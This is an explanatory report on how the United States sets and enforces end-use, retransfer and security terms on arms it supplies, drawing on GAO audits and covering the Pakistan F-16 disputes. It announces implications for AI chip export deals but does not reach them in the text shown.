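# How the United States has responded when arms recipients broke end-use and retransfer terms, and what that suggests for AI chip deals

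## What arms recipients promise and what US law threatens

The United States is the world's largest supplier of weapons to other governments. It has supplied more than 100 foreign partners, and transfers reached a record $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). In return, each recipient makes promises about what it will use the weapons for, who may hold them and how securely it will keep them. These promises are called *end-use terms*, and US law sets penalties for breaking them. The US government now attaches similar terms to exports of advanced AI chips, and it has decades of experience deciding how to respond when friendly governments break the terms on arms.

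### How a government gets American weapons

A government can buy weapons from the US government, buy them from an American company, or receive them as aid.

The first channel is the Foreign Military Sales program. *LOA Standard Terms and Conditions* (2024), a textbook chapter from the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation University (DSCU), describes such a sale as working much like a contract. The foreign government sends a letter of request. The United States answers with a *letter of offer and acceptance* (LOA), which lists the items, their estimated price and delivery dates, and an expiration date. The buyer accepts by signing before that date and paying an initial deposit. The Pentagon then supplies the items from its own stocks or orders them from manufacturers on the buyer's behalf. Because the sale goes through the US government, it can stop a shipment without the consent of the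 manufacturer or the buyer.

In a direct commercial sale, the American company negotiates directly with the foreign buyer but needs an export license from the State Department. Section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), the main US statute on arms sales, lets the President require, as a condition of export, that a given item be sold government-to-government rather than commercially, according to the text on GovInfo.

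When the US provides equipment as aid through the Pentagon's Building Partner Capacity programs, one part of the US government sells it to another. The foreign military receives the equipment but is not a party to the sale, so it signs no letter of offer. Its promises are in a separate bilateral agreement, which officials call a section 505 agreement after the provision of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 that requires it.

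### Where the promises are written down

Section 3(a) of the AECA, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, forbids the government to sell or lease a weapon to any country unless four conditions hold:

- The President finds that supplying the country will strengthen US security and promote world peace.
- The country has agreed not to give the item to anyone who is not its own officer, employee or agent, and not to use it, or let others use it, for purposes other than those for which the United States supplied it. Either step needs the President's prior consent.
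- The country has agreed to keep the item secure, with "substantially the same degree of security protection" that the United States gives it.
- The country is otherwise eligible to buy.

A recipient makes a *retransfer* when it passes an item on to another country, force or company. The President may consent only if the United States would itself supply that item to the new holder. For major equipment that originally cost $14 million or more, and for other items that cost $50 million or more, the President must normally certify the plan to Congress and wait 30 days, during which Congress can pass a resolution against it. The wait is 15 days if the new holder belongs to NATO or is one of five other close allies.

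In the letter of offer, the buyer promises to meet these conditions. The letter's standard terms, published by the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), restrict use to listed purposes and forbid retransfer without written US consent. The buyer also agrees not to modify or copy the items without permission, and to let American inspectors check stocks and records. Every buyer promises not to send the weapons to Cyprus or use them to deepen the island's division. This promise stems from the dispute over Turkey's 1974 invasion. The two governments must settle any disagreement about the terms by consultation, and may not refer it to an international tribunal or third party.

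DSCU notes that the standard terms are the same for every country. The Pentagon revises them from time to time, but each sale stays under the version in force when it was signed. So the standard terms do not explain cases in which Washington treats two buyers differently after similar breaches.

Recipients of grant aid promise somewhat more. Under Section 505, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, they make the same promises on use, transfer and security. They also agree to permit "continuous observation and review" as the President may require, and to return items they no longer need unless the President agrees otherwise. Some countries have also signed broader defense treaties with their own use restrictions, such as the 1952 agreement between the United States and Israel.

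### Permitted purposes

Section 4 of the AECA, in the U.S. Code under *Purposes for which military sales or leases by the United States* are authorized, allows sales to friendly countries solely for these purposes:

- internal security
- legitimate self-defense
- preventing or hindering the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them, which Congress added in 2002
- regional or collective arrangements consistent with the United Nations Charter
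- collective measures that the United Nations requests to maintain or restore peace
- public works and other development activities by the armed forces of less developed countries

An individual agreement can be narrower than this list, and the recipient must then keep to the narrower terms.

The two purposes that matter most in practice, "internal security" and "legitimate self-defense", have no legal definition. *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service report, notes that neither the AECA nor the Foreign Assistance Act defines them, and neither did the laws that preceded those acts. The President or Congress has to decide what the terms mean in each case. If a government uses American jets to destroy a weapons plant across its border, it will call the raid self-defense against a future attack, its neighbor will call it aggression,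 and section 4 does not settle the dispute. Questions about custody are usually easier because they depend on physical facts, such as whether a missile is in its storage container.

### The three kinds of violation

US law recognizes three kinds of violation, which GAO calls purpose, transfer and security violations. A *purpose violation* is an unauthorized use, such as when a country buys tanks to defend itself and then uses them to annex a neighboring province. A *transfer violation* occurs when the recipient hands an item to someone the United States has not approved, such as when an army lends its American armored vehicles to an allied militia. A *security violation* is a failure to safeguard an item, such as when an air force leaves shoulder-fired missiles in an unguarded warehouse, even if nobody steals them.

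The heavy penalties apply only to a *substantial violation*. A breach can be substantial because of the quantities involved or the gravity of its consequences, so a single advanced missile in the wrong hands might qualify. The statute sets no threshold for either, and State Department officials told GAO that the judgment is subjective. They said they might weigh the harm to the United States, the effect on foreign relations, the protection of technology and the country's earlier violations. The foreign relations factor concerns how much Washington needs the country and has little to do with what the country did.

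The consequences also depend on the kind of violation.

| Consequence in law | Purpose | Transfer | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress if a substantial violation may have occurred | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report to Congress even if the violation is minor | No | Yes | No |
| After a finding: no US credits or loan guarantees for arms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After a finding: no cash sales, and no deliveries from earlier sales | Yes | No | No |
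| After a finding: no further grant aid, if the misused items came as aid | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under section 3(c), only an unauthorized use triggers the bar on cash sales and deliveries (fourth row). Short accounts of the law, including the Congressional Research Service's, tend to omit this distinction and describe the penalty as a single bar on credits, sales and deliveries. A rich country that pays cash and lends its armored vehicles to a militia would lose access to American credit, which it doesn't need. Section 3(c) would not block its cash orders or shipments unless the loan also counted as an unauthorized use. To stop the shipments without such a finding, Washington would need another power.

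### Reports to Congress

The executive has two separate duties to inform Congress, both of which the President has delegated to the Secretary of State. Under section 3(c)(2), the executive must report promptly once it receives information that a substantial violation of any of the three kinds "may have occurred". According to the Congressional Research Service, the report need not reach any conclusion, only show that the President has received information pointing to a possible substantial violation by a particular country. A report has no automatic consequences, and the administration need not do anything more after sending it.

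Section 3(e) covers only retransfers, but of any size. If the President receives "any information" that a transfer "has been made" without consent, the President must report it immediately to the Speaker of the House and to the foreign affairs committees of both chambers. GAO reads this duty as beginning only once the State Department has confirmed the transfer, which lets the department decide when the President has to report.

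### How a country becomes ineligible

*Ineligibility* is the AECA's penalty for a substantial violation. It takes effect only if the President determines that the violation happened and reports this to Congress in writing, or if Congress makes the same determination by joint resolution.

If the finding would stop cash sales and deliveries, the President may let them continue by certifying to Congress that ending them would have a "significant adverse impact on United States security". This waiver does not restore credits or loan guarantees, and it does not apply if Congress has passed, or later passes, its own joint resolution declaring the country ineligible. When Congress rewrote the rules in 1976, it left the President no power to continue grant aid on national security grounds after a finding.

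Congress can overrule the President by joint resolution, but a President who opposes the finding can veto the resolution like an ordinary bill. Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. Congress can also pass a separate law imposing whatever penalty it likes, but the President can veto that too. Ineligibility therefore normally depends on a President who may not want to impose it and who can waive a large part of the penalty afterward.

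A country stays ineligible until the President determines that the violation has ceased and the country has given satisfactory assurances that it will not happen again. The statute sets no minimum period. A violation that consists of a single air raid ceases almost at once, but an occupation that continues for years would be much harder to describe as having ceased. Congress can also lift a penalty sooner by exempting the country by law.

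### Suspension without a finding

The executive can stop arms deliveries without any of this. Section 2(b) of the AECA (U.S. Code, *Title 22*) has the Secretary of State decide "whether there will be delivery or other performance" under a sale or export, so that arms transfers serve US foreign policy. Section 42(e) (*General provisions*) requires every government-to-government sales contract to let the United States cancel or suspend it "under unusual or compelling circumstances if the national interest so requires". The power is broader for commercial sales, where the Secretary may revoke, suspend or amend an export license without notice whenever the Secretary thinks it advisable.

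None of these provisions mentions a violation. The executive can use them because of a suspected breach, because of a coup, or to gain leverage in an unrelated negotiation. A halt of this kind is a *suspension*, and it does not settle whether the recipient committed a substantial violation. The Congressional Research Service observed that the President or Congress can still decide that question later, or never decide it. As of its 2012 review, no President or Congress had found a substantial violation since 1976. The law that produced the current procedure for findings, passed that June, also created the informal alternative to the formal penalty by adding section 42(e) and the words about delivery in section 2(b).

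An administration has clear reasons to choose the alternative. A finding means telling Congress in writing that a partner seriously violated its commitments. In a purpose case, it also commits the United States to a view of what counts as self-defense, which other governments can cite when the United States or an ally does something similar. The penalties then apply to entire categories, either all credits or all deliveries. If they are too severe, the President has to sign a second awkward document certifying that they would do unacceptable harm to American security.

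A suspension can cover as little as one shipment or one type of bomb. It can begin before anyone has established the facts, and the Secretary of State can end it at any time, without new assurances from the recipient or a declaration that the violation has stopped. That flexibility weakens deterrence, because a recipient that expects deliveries to resume once attention fades has less reason to change its conduct than one that must first meet legal conditions.

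Suspension can also cost money. Under DSCA's standard terms, the United States pays its suppliers' termination costs when it cancels or suspends a letter of offer. The buyer may not get everything back, and DSCU expects that the two governments will generally have to negotiate a political settlement over the money and the equipment. But under the same clause of DSCA's terms, merely ceasing deliveries does not count as suspending the letter. An administration can apparently withhold deliveries while leaving the letter in force, and so avoid the termination costs, at least for a while.

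The contractual right to cancel or suspend ends when the weapons are delivered, and section 3(c) contains no power to take back what a recipient already holds. Under either, the United States can only threaten to withhold future supplies. The strength of that threat depends on what the recipient still needs from the United States, such as the rest of an order, ammunition, or spare parts for aircraft it already flies.

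## How a suspected violation is found and investigated

When the US government supplies a weapon directly to another government, an officer in a US embassy is usually the first to raise a suspected violation. The Pentagon logs it, and an office at the State Department investigates. A separate State Department program checks commercial sales.

GAO examined the government-to-government process in its September 2025 audit, which covered incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The auditors studied 12 incidents closely, met officials from 10 of the embassies concerned and visited five countries. They chose the 12 to include different kinds of violation and both open and closed inquiries, so the share that went wrong among them can't be generalized to all incidents. GAO did not name the countries in its published examples.

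### What embassy officers check

Section 40A of the AECA requires the President to run a monitoring program that gives "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that recipients comply with the terms on use, transfer and security. DSCA manages the Pentagon's program, Golden Sentry, but security cooperation officers at US embassies do most of the checking. The same officers manage arms transfers to the host country and work with its officials on them.

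Nearly all equipment gets at least *routine* monitoring. Under DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of the Pentagon's security assistance manual, officers should look at American equipment when they have the chance during other work, and must record an observation at least once a quarter. On one base visit that GAO's auditors joined, officers watched mechanics working on American helicopters and then filled in a form that included a question about whether they had reported a potential violation. They had found none. In another country, an officer noticed markings on American vehicles which suggested that the partner had transferred them to a unit without US approval. A routine check can catch only what is visible on that base that day, so it can't account for the partner's other vehicles, including any that have already left the base.

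Sensitive items, such as night-vision devices and certain missiles, get *enhanced* monitoring. Once a year, officers count them by serial number and inspect the partner's storage sites. One officer told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if one was broken, examined the missile for tampering. At another post, officers found during a count that some night-vision devices were missing. Annual inspections are good at catching losses, poor storage and clumsy tampering, but a partner could still lend out a launcher after one inspection and have it back before the next.

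In February 2026, President Trump's executive order *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) directed the Pentagon to set clear criteria for enhanced monitoring. DSCA issued them in May in its *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026). A military department that wants to add an item must now consider whether losing it would expose critical technology or encryption, or put an easily hidden weapon such as a shoulder-fired missile into hostile hands. A general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank must sign the request. DSCA described the change as strengthening the program, though the signature requirement makes it somewhat harder to add an item to the list. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* interpreted the order's instructions on monitoring and retransfer as mostly implying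 less regulation.

### Why the checks seldom reveal misuse

An inventory shows whether the partner still has a missile. If the partner has fired it, the officer marks it as expended, and the entry doesn't identify the target. Golden Sentry can therefore work as planned and still miss the most serious kind of purpose violation, firing the missile at a prohibited target.

GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) reviewed equipment that the United States had given to El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras. Pentagon officials acknowledged to GAO that Golden Sentry was designed to verify the custody and physical security of equipment, not how recipients use it. Daniel Erickson wrote for the Pentagon that officers on monitoring visits do not watch the equipment in operation and so "are unlikely to observe any misuse" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2022).

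The clearest example in that review concerned Jeeps that the Pentagon had given to Guatemala. Between August 2018 and October 2021, officials received several allegations that Guatemala was using them for unauthorized purposes. In one case, the Pentagon concluded that Guatemala had deployed them to intimidate US embassy officials. But neither the Pentagon nor the State Department recorded most of the allegations, so neither could look for a pattern.

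Pentagon officials said they learned of misuse mainly from outside reports, but they had not considered looking into the ones GAO found. The Miami Herald had reported that Honduran military police used American-made rifles against protesters. The State Department never determined whether the rifles came from a US program, according to The Washington Times. The Pentagon, which supplies M4 rifles to Honduras, did not answer when GAO asked whether it had reviewed the Herald's report.

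The manual requires officers to report any sign of misuse. For white phosphorus and cluster munitions, it also requires them to keep informed of how the partner uses the weapons in operations. Every sale agreement since late November 1999 must preserve the US right to verify credible reports of unauthorized use. DSCA's director can order a *focused verification assessment*, in which officers inspect specified items at specified places by a set date. But this follow-up depends on someone first reporting the suspected misuse, and inspecting a weapon in storage after a battle may not settle how the partner used it.

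GAO recommended in 2022 that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how recipients use U.S. arms. The Pentagon agreed, but in December 2025 its officials were still working with the State Department to set up a study. GAO listed the recommendation as open in mid-2026.

### When officers cannot reach the weapons

Even the inventories can become unreliable in wartime, when losses are most likely. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) assessed the checks on sensitive American items in Israel, to which the United States sent $13.4 billion in military aid after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Pentagon had records for 69% of the items subject to enhanced monitoring before the war, but for only 44% by November 2024, according to Noury (2025), in *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel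 improperly tracked*. The Dayton Daily News reported that the 44% refers to items available for inspection, so the shortfall does not simply reflect weapons that had gone to the front.

The inspector general blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. Officials also said they had been unable to track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces were already using much of the equipment. If a sensitive item had disappeared, Washington would therefore have had trouble telling whether Israeli forces had fired it or someone had stolen it. The figures do not show that Israel broke its terms.

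Since 2022 the Pentagon has allowed some partners in war zones to count the items themselves and report the results. DSCA must first declare the area a hostile environment and approve the arrangement, and the partner must sign a written procedure. Officers then enter the items in the database as "Observed by Partner Nation". Serial numbers and approved barcode scanners make accidental errors less likely. But the evidence comes from the government whose compliance is in question, so the method works best with partners that want to comply.

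More staff can also help. In Ukraine, early Pentagon reviews found gaps in how sensitive items were tracked, and later reviews found marked improvement after the United States expanded enhanced monitoring and hired more people, according to The Intercept's *The State Department Isn’t Telling Congress When U.S. Weapons Fall Into the* (2025).

### Other ways Washington finds out

Officials sometimes learn of an incident without an embassy check. In the Pentagon's records, GAO found 12 potential violations that US officials had learned of from the press or social media, and another 15 in which the partner itself had reported a loss, a storage problem or a modification. Embassy officers warned that some partners are more willing or able to report such incidents than others. None of the kinds of self-report that GAO described was an admission of forbidden use.

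DSCA also sends teams from Washington on *compliance assessment visits*, which turned up four potential violations, including possible transfers to unauthorized repair shops. DSCA publishes a schedule of visits at the start of the fiscal year, the embassy tells the partner that one is coming, and DSCA confirms 90 days ahead which items it wants to see. This gives the partner ample time to replace a missing lock or call back a vehicle it has lent out. A permanently lost item or an irreversible modification would be harder to hide. US intelligence identified two more incidents.

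### Whether the officer reports it

The Pentagon's manual requires officers to report every potential violation immediately to the State Department, DSCA and the regional military command. Officers told GAO that in practice they use their own judgment. Those in four countries said that when they found a security fault, such as the wrong kind of lock on a storeroom, they might try to get the partner to fix it before reporting it.

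Discretion over what to report is sensible for a door lock, but it also covers cases where the officer has a reason to stay quiet. A Defense Department official told GAO that officers might not tell the State Department about poorly secured night-vision devices because they worried that a formal report could disrupt relations with the partner. An officer who reports the host country's army may soon need its help with a delivery. Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported for this reason, because they leave no record to count.

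The State Department has not told officers which incidents to report, and its officials disagreed. One thought officers should report any failure to meet the security rules at a site that holds sensitive weapons. Another thought officers could handle a problem such as a hole in the fence themselves, without reporting it. Officials did not expect to hear about every weapon lost in combat, though one said a loss caused by the partner's carelessness could be a violation.

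The State Department also sometimes learns of incidents late. In one case, DSCA, the regional command and the embassy exchanged information about an incident for more than a year before DSCA told the State Department. The department's investigators learned of seventeen incidents more than a month after DSCA did.

### The Pentagon's incident tracker

DSCA gives each reported incident a number, judges whether the report is complete and credible, collects more information where necessary and passes it to the State Department. It keeps the results in a tracker that both departments can see. In February 2025 the tracker held 158 incidents, most of them dating from 2019 to 2024. GAO checked how many entries had any information about the status of the State Department's investigation or about what it had found:

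| Investigation | Some information on status or findings | No information | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| Closed | 62 | 43 | 105 |
| Total | 82 | 76 | 158 |

Of the 53 open cases, 23 had been with the State Department for more than three years. The tracker had some information on 62 closed cases, but 30 of those had no clear finding, such as whether a violation had taken place. A reader could therefore learn the outcome of only 32 cases, fewer than a third of all closed cases.

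The total of 158 is a poor measure of how often partners break their terms. Some of the incidents were not violations, and the tracker misses others. GAO found three incidents that sources had reported directly to the State Department but that were missing from the tracker, because State Department officials can update entries but cannot add new ones. The tracker is also probably more likely to capture losses than misuse, because officers count sensitive missiles every year but rarely see a bomb or rifle in use. DSCA's regional managers enter information in different ways, which makes trends hard to identify.

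### The State Department's inquiry

The State Department's Office of Regional Security and Arms Transfers is responsible for investigating suspected violations. Its officials told GAO that they typically start by contacting the embassy's security cooperation officers, the department's intelligence bureau or other agencies. So the office often goes back to the people who sent the report, and it can learn little if they have no access to the site or the item.

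The investigators also consult the department's lawyers in the Office of the Legal Adviser. The lawyers can compare the facts with what the partner signed, but they cannot find a breach of a term that the agreement left vague. In one of GAO's 12 cases, DSCA reported that a partner might be using an aircraft for unauthorized purposes. The State Department decided this was not a violation because the letter of offer had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. It then told the embassy to get the requirements clarified.

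If the evidence of a violation is sufficient, the office writes a memo to the under secretary for arms control and international security, who decides whether the violation is substantial. Officials said they usually wait until they have confirmed a violation before considering whether to inform Congress, although the law requires a report once a substantial violation "may have occurred".

An inquiry can follow these steps fairly quickly. In January 2023 the office learned that a partner had moved military vehicles between units of its own government. It asked the embassy for more information, read the transfer agreements and consulted the lawyers. By March it had concluded that the move was not a violation but needed correcting. It was still working on the correction with the partner in April 2025.

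Other cases were not handled this way. In April 2022 the office learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker contained the missile's serial number, which could have helped an investigator identify the original sale and the partner responsible for guarding the missile. The entry showed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO that he had never investigated it.

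In February 2020, the Pentagon recorded an allegation that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organization. The case was still open five years later, but the responsible official did not remember it when GAO interviewed him in March 2025. He said he would need to learn more, probably from DSCA or the embassy, about how the partner had acquired the vehicle before deciding whether to gather further information.

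Officials said the office looks into every incident it hears about, but they could not say how many it had reviewed. The missile case contradicts their claim, and the records for most other incidents are too sparse to check it. The State Department could produce documents on its findings or actions for only two of the 12 selected cases. For the rest, officials searched old emails, which the department could lose when an employee leaves.

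The office has no required steps or deadlines for an inquiry, and its staff have competing duties. It took over the work around 2019, yet in July 2024 the department's Foreign Affairs Manual still made a different office responsible for reporting violations to Congress. The department later deleted that provision, and in September 2025 the manual did not assign investigations to any office. A 1993 memo explained how to bring cases to the under secretary, but the officials GAO interviewed had never heard of it. The department showed that it can write such procedures in 2023, when it adopted a three-stage process for reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons. The second stage includes checking for possible violations of the arms agreements.

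Officers at one embassy heard nothing back about incidents in their country and assumed that the State Department had found no violation. Officials can therefore mistake an unfinished inquiry for a finding of no violation when the partner next asks for weapons. In one case the office had not finished examining whether a partner had tampered with an American weapon in November 2023, and by February 2025 the US government was considering giving that partner more weapons like it.

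### State's reply to the audit

GAO recommended that the State Department:

1. define which incidents embassies and DSCA must report, and how soon
2. set required steps and deadlines for investigations
3. assign responsibility for investigations in the Foreign Affairs Manual
4. record the status and findings of each investigation
5. share them with DSCA and the embassies
6. establish a procedure for deciding whether to report an incident to Congress, and record each decision

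In a September 3, 2025 reply, which GAO reproduced, the department agreed to all six recommendations and said its guidance on the second, fourth and sixth would "include additional resources necessary" to carry them out. That wording leaves open who will supply the money and staff. Officials had already blamed competing duties for the lack of guidance. As The Intercept pointed out, GAO cannot force an agency to act.

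In mid-2026 GAO still listed all six recommendations as open, with work planned or promised on each but no step completed. Written instructions alone may not change much, because at the time of the audit the State Department office was already supposed to share its findings with DSCA and the embassies under the Pentagon's manual, and GAO found that it did not do so consistently. The autumn 2026 version of DSCA's manual still makes that office responsible for investigating potential violations and updating the Pentagon on each inquiry, but sets no deadline for finishing one. Trump's February order also created a group from the State, Defense and Commerce departments to coordinate their end-use monitoring.

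### Blue Lantern checks on commercial sales

GAO's 2025 audit did not cover weapons that foreign buyers purchase directly from American companies. The State Department monitors those sales through a program called Blue Lantern. *End-use monitoring*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies the program to all exports under the department's arms export rules. Embassy staff make the checks case by case and can do so before the department grants a license, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery. The early checks have an advantage over Golden Sentry's inventories because the department can still refuse the sale.

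Checkers typically try to confirm that the foreign buyer exists, placed the order and can be trusted with the goods. The department closed more than 350 cases in fiscal year 2025 and rated 27% of them unfavorable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the program's annual report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The unfavorable rate for North Africa and the Middle East was 33%, down from 55.3% a year earlier. The most common reason for an unfavorable rating was refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 20 cases, checkers could not confirm the order or the delivery, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed.

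An unfavorable result therefore usually gives the department a reason for distrust, not proof that someone diverted a weapon. In fiscal year 2022, 67 of 226 closed checks were unfavorable, but the department documented no diversion and only three unauthorized reexports or retransfers, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*. The consequences mostly affect companies and individual licenses. The department may reject an application, remove a party from a license, add a name to its watch list of about 295,000 entities or refer the case to its compliance office.

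Checks after delivery have been weaker, at least in the past. GAO's *Persian Gulf* (2011) examined 13 of them in six Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In 10 of the 13, officials did not visit the end user, and they closed two without confirmation that the goods had arrived. How closely officials monitored the same kind of equipment also depended on how it was sold. In Saudi Arabia, Pentagon officials were still counting thousands of second-generation night-vision devices that the kingdom had bought through the US government in the early 1990s. Since 2005 the State Department had licensed commercial sales of thousands of more advanced devices to the kingdom, but it did not track those by serial number or take regular inventories.

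## Reprimand and closer monitoring: Pakistan's F-16s

When the State Department confirms a breach, its mildest option is to complain in private. In August 2019, it sent a letter to the head of Pakistan's air force complaining that Pakistan had moved American F-16 fighter jets and missiles to bases the United States had not approved. The letter became public only in December, when *U.S. News & World Report* obtained it. Pakistan kept its jets, and the United States continued to offer to support and upgrade them.

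This episode is separate from an older dispute, in which the United States refused for years to deliver F-16s that Pakistan had already paid for. That response was much harsher, but it was prompted by Pakistan's nuclear program rather than misuse of American weapons.

### The jets that Pakistan paid for and never received

Pakistan received its first F-16s in the early 1980s, when the United States wanted its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Many in Congress were uneasy about Pakistan's effort to build a nuclear bomb. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid and military equipment to go to the country in a given year only if the President certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. In 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, President George H. W. Bush could no longer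 make that certification.

The cutoff blocked delivery of 28 F-16s. Pressler (1995), the amendment's sponsor, told the Senate in *Pakistan and the F-16's* that American taxpayers had financed 11 of them and that Pakistan had paid about $650 million for the other 17. The United States kept all 28 in storage, at an estimated $1.4 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Says He Will Try to Help Pakistan*. President Clinton said in April 1995 that it was not right "to keep the money and the equipment" (MEED), but the law did not let him release the jets. Pressler suggested sending 11 to the Philippines and selling 17 to Taiwan.

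By December 1998 the United States had paid back $157 million, which it raised by selling aircraft components to other countries, according to Dewitte (1998), in *U.S., Pakistan hope for resolution soon to F-16 issue*. The two governments settled the rest that month. Under the terms in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1998), Pakistan dropped a claim of $463.7 million in return for:

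- $324.6 million from a Treasury fund that pays for legal settlements
- about $2.3 million from the Defense Department, as a refund on related equipment
- up to $140 million in goods and other benefits, including about $60 million of white wheat

Compensation came eight years late. The cash covered about 70% of Pakistan's claim, and the goods, which included wheat, brought the total slightly above the claim if counted at face value.

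Pressler told the Senate that Pakistan had given the United States repeated assurances about its uranium enrichment and nuclear purchases during the 1980s, and had broken every one. But none of these assurances concerned what Pakistan did with American weapons, so the cutoff doesn't count as enforcement of end-use terms.

The Pressler Amendment also stopped supply unless the President certified in writing that Pakistan had no bomb, whereas the AECA lets a President keep selling by not making a finding. Bush would have had to certify something his own government no longer believed. Even after the cutoff, Senator Pressler noted, the United States licensed commercial exports of spare parts to Pakistan, including parts for the F-16s it already had.

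### The security plan of 2006

The United States did not resume major weapons supplies until late 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. In June 2006 the Bush administration notified Congress of a plan to sell Pakistan 36 new F-16s for an estimated $3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combat Aircraft Sales to South Asia*. Upgrades for Pakistan's older jets, along with engines and munitions, brought the package to about $5 billion. Pakistan contracted for only 18 new jets. By January 2008 it had not used its option to buy the other 18, according to Grimmett's *U.S. Arms Sales to Pakistan* (2008).

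Members of Congress worried above all that China would get a close look at the jets. Pakistan was developing a fighter together with China, and the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had confessed in 2004 to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran. At a July hearing, recorded in the House Committee on International Relations' *Proposed Sale of F-16 Aircraft and Weapons Systems to Pakistan* (2006), Assistant Secretary of State John Hillen described a special security plan. Governments rarely make such details public, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Lawmakers Scold Administration Over F-16 Sale to Pakistan* pointed out. The plan had these main elements:

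- American officials would survey the bases, and the United States would deliver no jets, equipment or munitions until Pakistan fully complied with the plan.
- There would be an inventory of the jets, their munitions and the related technical data twice a year. (The Federation's summary has "annual", but Hillen said "semiannual".)
- Pakistan would keep the jets in restricted areas, away from aircraft of other foreign makes. Only approved members of its air force could enter, under a two-person rule.
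- Only Pakistani air force personnel could maintain the jets, and they could do no more than remove and replace certain parts. Contractors and foreigners could not work on them.
- Pakistan would need US approval in advance to fly the jets outside its own territory or to use them in exercises and operations with other countries.

Hillen said the plan greatly exceeded the US Air Force's own standards for protecting these weapons. Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the sale but called the plan inadequate. Representative Brad Sherman warned that hundreds of Pakistani pilots and engineers would come to know the jets intimately, and that any of them could take drawings and photographs to a meeting with Chinese agents. No inventory could prevent that kind of leak. Sherman wanted the government to leave the most sensitive electronics off the planes.

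The committee had little time to press for changes. The State Department had skipped the 20-day informal review that had been customary before formal notice since 1976, and Lantos believed it had done so to stop the committee from insisting on a stronger plan. Once formally notified, Congress had 30 days to pass a law blocking the sale. After that, the committee would lose most of its influence over the terms.

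The final agreement also limited where Pakistan could keep the jets. According to The Week, the approved bases were Mushaf, in Punjab province, and Shahbaz, in Sindh. CLAWS, a military think tank in New Delhi, adds that Pakistan could store its American AMRAAM air-to-air missiles only at Mushaf, and that US technical security teams began moving into both bases around 2012. CLAWS is not neutral about Pakistan, but a Pentagon notice in the Congressional Record (2019) confirms the monitoring. Congress had required round-the-clock monitoring of both the advanced F-16s and the AMRAAMs in the original letter of offer.

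Very few of these terms restrict whom Pakistan could fight with the jets, since nearly all concern access to them. The formal notice of the sale mentioned close air support against terrorists, but Hillen told the committee that the jets would serve Pakistan's "legitimate self-defense needs", which is one of the purposes the AECA permits. The Indian defense minister had warned that Pakistan would direct the weapons toward India. Washington dealt with that danger partly by withholding technology. Hillen said the jets would lack what they needed to penetrate another country's well-defended airspace, a limit that did not depend on Pakistan keeping its word.

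### The air battle of February 2019

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India responded with an air strike near Balakot, inside Pakistan, and the two air forces fought over Kashmir on February 27.

India said that Pakistan had used F-16s in the battle and fired AMRAAMs, and that an Indian pilot had shot down one of the F-16s. It displayed pieces of an AMRAAM as evidence, NDTV reported. Pakistan denied using F-16s and said it had flown JF-17s, the fighter it makes with China, according to Scroll.in. But in April its military spokesman said it was "immaterial" whether an F-16 or a JF-17 had shot down two Indian aircraft.

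The missile fragments are fairly good evidence that F-16s took part, because Pakistan had bought its AMRAAMs to arm those jets. But the fragments don't show where the jet was when it fired. An AMRAAM can hit a target well beyond the pilot's sight, so a pilot could have launched it from Pakistan's side and still left debris on India's. The jet's location matters because the plan Hillen described required US approval only for flights outside Pakistan.

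Even proof that a Pakistani F-16 had fired on an Indian aircraft would not have established that Pakistan used the jet for a prohibited purpose. India had bombed Pakistani territory the day before, and Pakistan would have called its response self-defense. To reject that argument, the State Department would have had to either cite a narrower term in the unpublished letter of offer or decide for itself which country was the aggressor.

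The US embassy in Islamabad said in early March that it was seeking more information about the reports. Later that month, the State Department said only that it was following the issue "very closely", according to The Quint.

### What the August letter confirmed

Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security, responded in a letter to Air Chief Marshal Mujahid Anwar Khan. The official in her post decides whether a violation is substantial. CLAWS and The Week quote the letter at length from the *U.S. News* report.

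Thompson wrote that Pakistan had "relocated, maintained and operated" F-16s and AMRAAMs at forward bases the United States had not approved. She called this "inconsistent with the F-16 Letter of Offer and Acceptance" and warned that it could give third parties access to sensitive American technology. The Week took "third parties" to mean China, which is probably right, given what Congress had feared in 2006.

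Thompson acknowledged in the letter that, as Pakistan had explained it, the movements were "in support of national defense objectives". So Pakistan had apparently admitted moving the jets and tried to justify it. Pakistan's embassy in Washington and the State Department both refused to comment on the letter, according to The Quint's *We Don’t Comment on Bilateral Agreements* (2019).

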